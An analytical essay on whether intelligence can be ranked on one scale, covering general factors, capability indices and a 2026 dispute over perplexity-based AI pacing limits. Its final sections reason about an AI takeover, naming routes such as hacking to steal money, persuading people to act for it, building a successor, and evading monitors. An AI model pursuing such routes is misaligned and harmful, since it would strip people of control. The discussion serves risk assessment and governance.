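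Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any behaviour a computer could carry out, one can choose a reference machine on which that behaviour scores close to the maximum. For example, an agent that only prints zeros scores well on a machine where a very short program generates a world that rewards zeros and permanently punishes anything else, while every other world needs a long program. An agent that is optimal on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another.

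Going back to the list doesn't help if it includes every environment a computer could generate. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent then ranks below any other, because for each way of behaving, some environment rewards exactly that, so even C would no longer rank below A.

We can still say that a good engineer is more capable than a program that prints zeros, but we base that judgment on the world we live in and the results we care about, neither of which can be derived from the theory of computation. To predict who would win a contest for control, we would need to weight abilities by how much they affect that contest.

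### Whether one ability must come at the expense of another

Kelly doubts that a machine could surpass us at everything, mainly because "You cannot optimize every dimension." He thinks a general mind would resemble a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a related argument from the no-free-lunch principle. He pictured mental abilities as sliders, where raising one usually lowers others, and pointed to savants, who have one extraordinary talent and severe difficulties elsewhere.

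*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that in most people, strength in one mental ability goes with strength in others. Savants are exceptions, and some have no notable deficits. The essay attributes many of our limits to biology. A larger brain would need more energy and might not fit through the birth canal. Nerve cells in the cortex are already so small that further shrinking would make them fire at random. People also spend a lot of mental effort getting along in a group, which a machine might not need to do.

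A trade-off also depends on a fixed budget. A small van can't carry more without losing speed, but a van with a larger engine can carry more and go faster. A developer with ten times as much computing power may be able to improve every ability at once. A general machine can also use specialised tools. If it can run Stockfish, it can play chess as well as Stockfish, giving up only some computing time.

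Kelly is probably right that a specialist will usually beat a generalist of the same size at the specialist's own task. This could help people defend themselves with specialised AI, but it gives no reason to expect a much larger generalist to stay below human level.

### General factors in people and machines

A single number can be a useful summary of many abilities if they usually rise together, even though it doesn't fit every case. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and puzzles with shapes. They summarise it with a *general factor*, a score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. In a varied set of tests, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of that variation.

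This makes strict rankings much more common, but still not the norm. Suppose ten tests have bell-shaped scores and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, which is on the high side for real tests. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people scores higher on all ten is then 2 in 11, or 18%, compared with 1 in 512 for unrelated abilities. In the other 82% of pairs, each person scores higher on at least one test.

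The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in John Vastola's *What is intelligence?* (2025), asks us to imagine an "athletic quotient" that would predict the winner of every Olympic event. No such number could work, because a build suited to weightlifting is a disadvantage in gymnastics. But fit people are generally better than unfit people at both running and jumping, so a rough measure of fitness would still help predict which of two strangers would do better at either. It would be of little use for comparing two champions from different sports.

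AI models show a stronger version of the same pattern. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about 100 language models on standard benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors for about 97%.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates how closely AI abilities are tied together. The models differed enormously in size and training, and increasing either tends to improve almost every ability. If psychologists gave the same tests to people aged 3 to 20, one factor would also dominate the results, because older children do better at nearly everything. The human figure of 40 to 50% comes mostly from people of similar ages, so a fair comparison would use models built with similar resources.

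The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a simple version, a model with capability C has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a is a positive number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests. But for any two models, the formula predicts that the one with the higher C will do better on *every* benchmark. It assumes the ladder that Kelly denies, and treats a model's peculiar strengths and weaknesses as errors.

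The index still tracks general progress well. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's errors to matter. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same field. Language models, for example, do better than the average person on IQ tests, but we can infer less from their scores than from a person's. People who do well on these tests tend to have other skills too, and nobody has shown that the same is true of machines.

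In a December 2026 review, *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is only one user's impression, but a single score can't settle such a choice, because which model is better depends on the work.

### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by a single number, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone.

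Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the three tokens that actually follow had probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The average of −log₂ of these probabilities is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call *loss*, is the logarithmic score used for forecasters with its sign reversed.

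OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on material from its own codebase that it had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of this kind, so a sudden fall in loss might signal abilities that nobody has thought to test.

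But the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect this second stage. He compared loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply from IT之家, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

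| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 and o3 are each ahead on one measure, like A and B in the earlier table. GPT-4.5's advantage in loss was equal to more than a year of progress at the old rate, but it was 12 points behind o3 on the index, or about ten months at the pace Epoch AI found. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

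Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. Mint's *Explained* lists four problems he acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He also admitted that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, smaller and smaller reductions in perplexity would correspond to larger leaps in ability, so the same drop in loss doesn't always represent the same increase in intelligence.

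A company could also manipulate its model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The first Z in the test material would make its perplexity infinite, although the model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. also think it plausible that further training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which a limit on perplexity wouldn't prevent. They would still welcome the limit as part of a broader agreement.

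Kaplan's alternative uses several measures. According to IT之家, he wants companies to test finished models with a capability index, check directly whether the models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

With a separate limit for each ability, a regulator doesn't have to decide which model is more intelligent overall, as it would with perplexity or an index. It could stop any model that was too good at evading monitors, even if the model's average score was unremarkable. But someone has to choose which abilities to test. If nobody thinks to test a new model's most dangerous ability, a crude general measure such as perplexity may provide the only warning.

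### Which abilities would decide a contest

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept Davis's point that intelligence is not a single quantity, but reply that humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees.

By the strict rule, people don't rank above chimpanzees. In experiments at Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered the positions of numerals shown for about a fifth of a second better than untrained students did, although people later matched him after practising. Kelly's squirrels, which remember where they put acorns better than we do, are a safer example. But people decide whether the squirrels' wood is cut down. So it can be obvious who would win a struggle for control even when "more intelligent" is undefined, and the argument for domination doesn't need the phrase.

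The argument needs some account of which abilities matter, and Chollet's objection is more useful here than Kelly's. A person who grew up alone in a forest would never reach the Moon, and might find less to eat than the chimpanzees. Our species existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Much of our advantage comes from language and from learning what earlier generations discovered, which lets knowledge accumulate. Davis makes a related point about brains. The growth in brain size before humans appeared was much larger than the final increase that produced us, but it brought no comparable power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

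A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written, so it starts with much of the knowledge that took us so long to collect. It doesn't automatically come with the laboratories, laws and working relationships through which people use that knowledge. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against a machine that companies connect to all of these than against one that has to build its own.

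A lead in science, technology or strategic planning can be decisive, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, only if the strong abilities make up for the weak ones. Suppose a takeover requires success at four tasks, and a machine has a 99% chance at each of the first three but only a 5% chance at the fourth. Its chance of succeeding at all four is just under 5%. Perfecting the first three would raise this only to 5%, whereas improving the fourth to 50% would raise it to 49%.

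Skill at chess or at proving theorems would help little with the fourth task. Skill at AI research might help much more, since a machine that excelled at it could build a successor without the same weakness. A machine that was very good at breaking into computers could steal money to pay for what it lacked. An exceptionally persuasive one could get people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. Skill at designing weapons might not be enough, because a machine might kill a great many people and still be unable to control the survivors or keep its own power supply running.

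Strategic planning is valuable in any contest, but feedback on it is so poor that it may be harder for a machine to become superhuman at strategy than at programming. AI research has the strongest case for being the most important ability, because success at it could improve all the others. It is also the most vulnerable to shortages of chips and experiments, and companies are already measuring it. If AI abilities keep rising together, as a general factor implies, a machine that is far ahead of us in research is less likely to be hopeless at persuasion.

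People might be able to defend themselves against a machine with superior abilities by exploiting its weakest one. A machine that programs brilliantly but can't tell when someone is lying to it might fall into a simple trap. But defenders would have to find the weakness in time, and failure at an easy task reveals little about what else a machine can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. A machine might miscount the letters in a word and still be able to break into a bank, so anyone who waits for a machine that beats people at everything could notice the danger too late.
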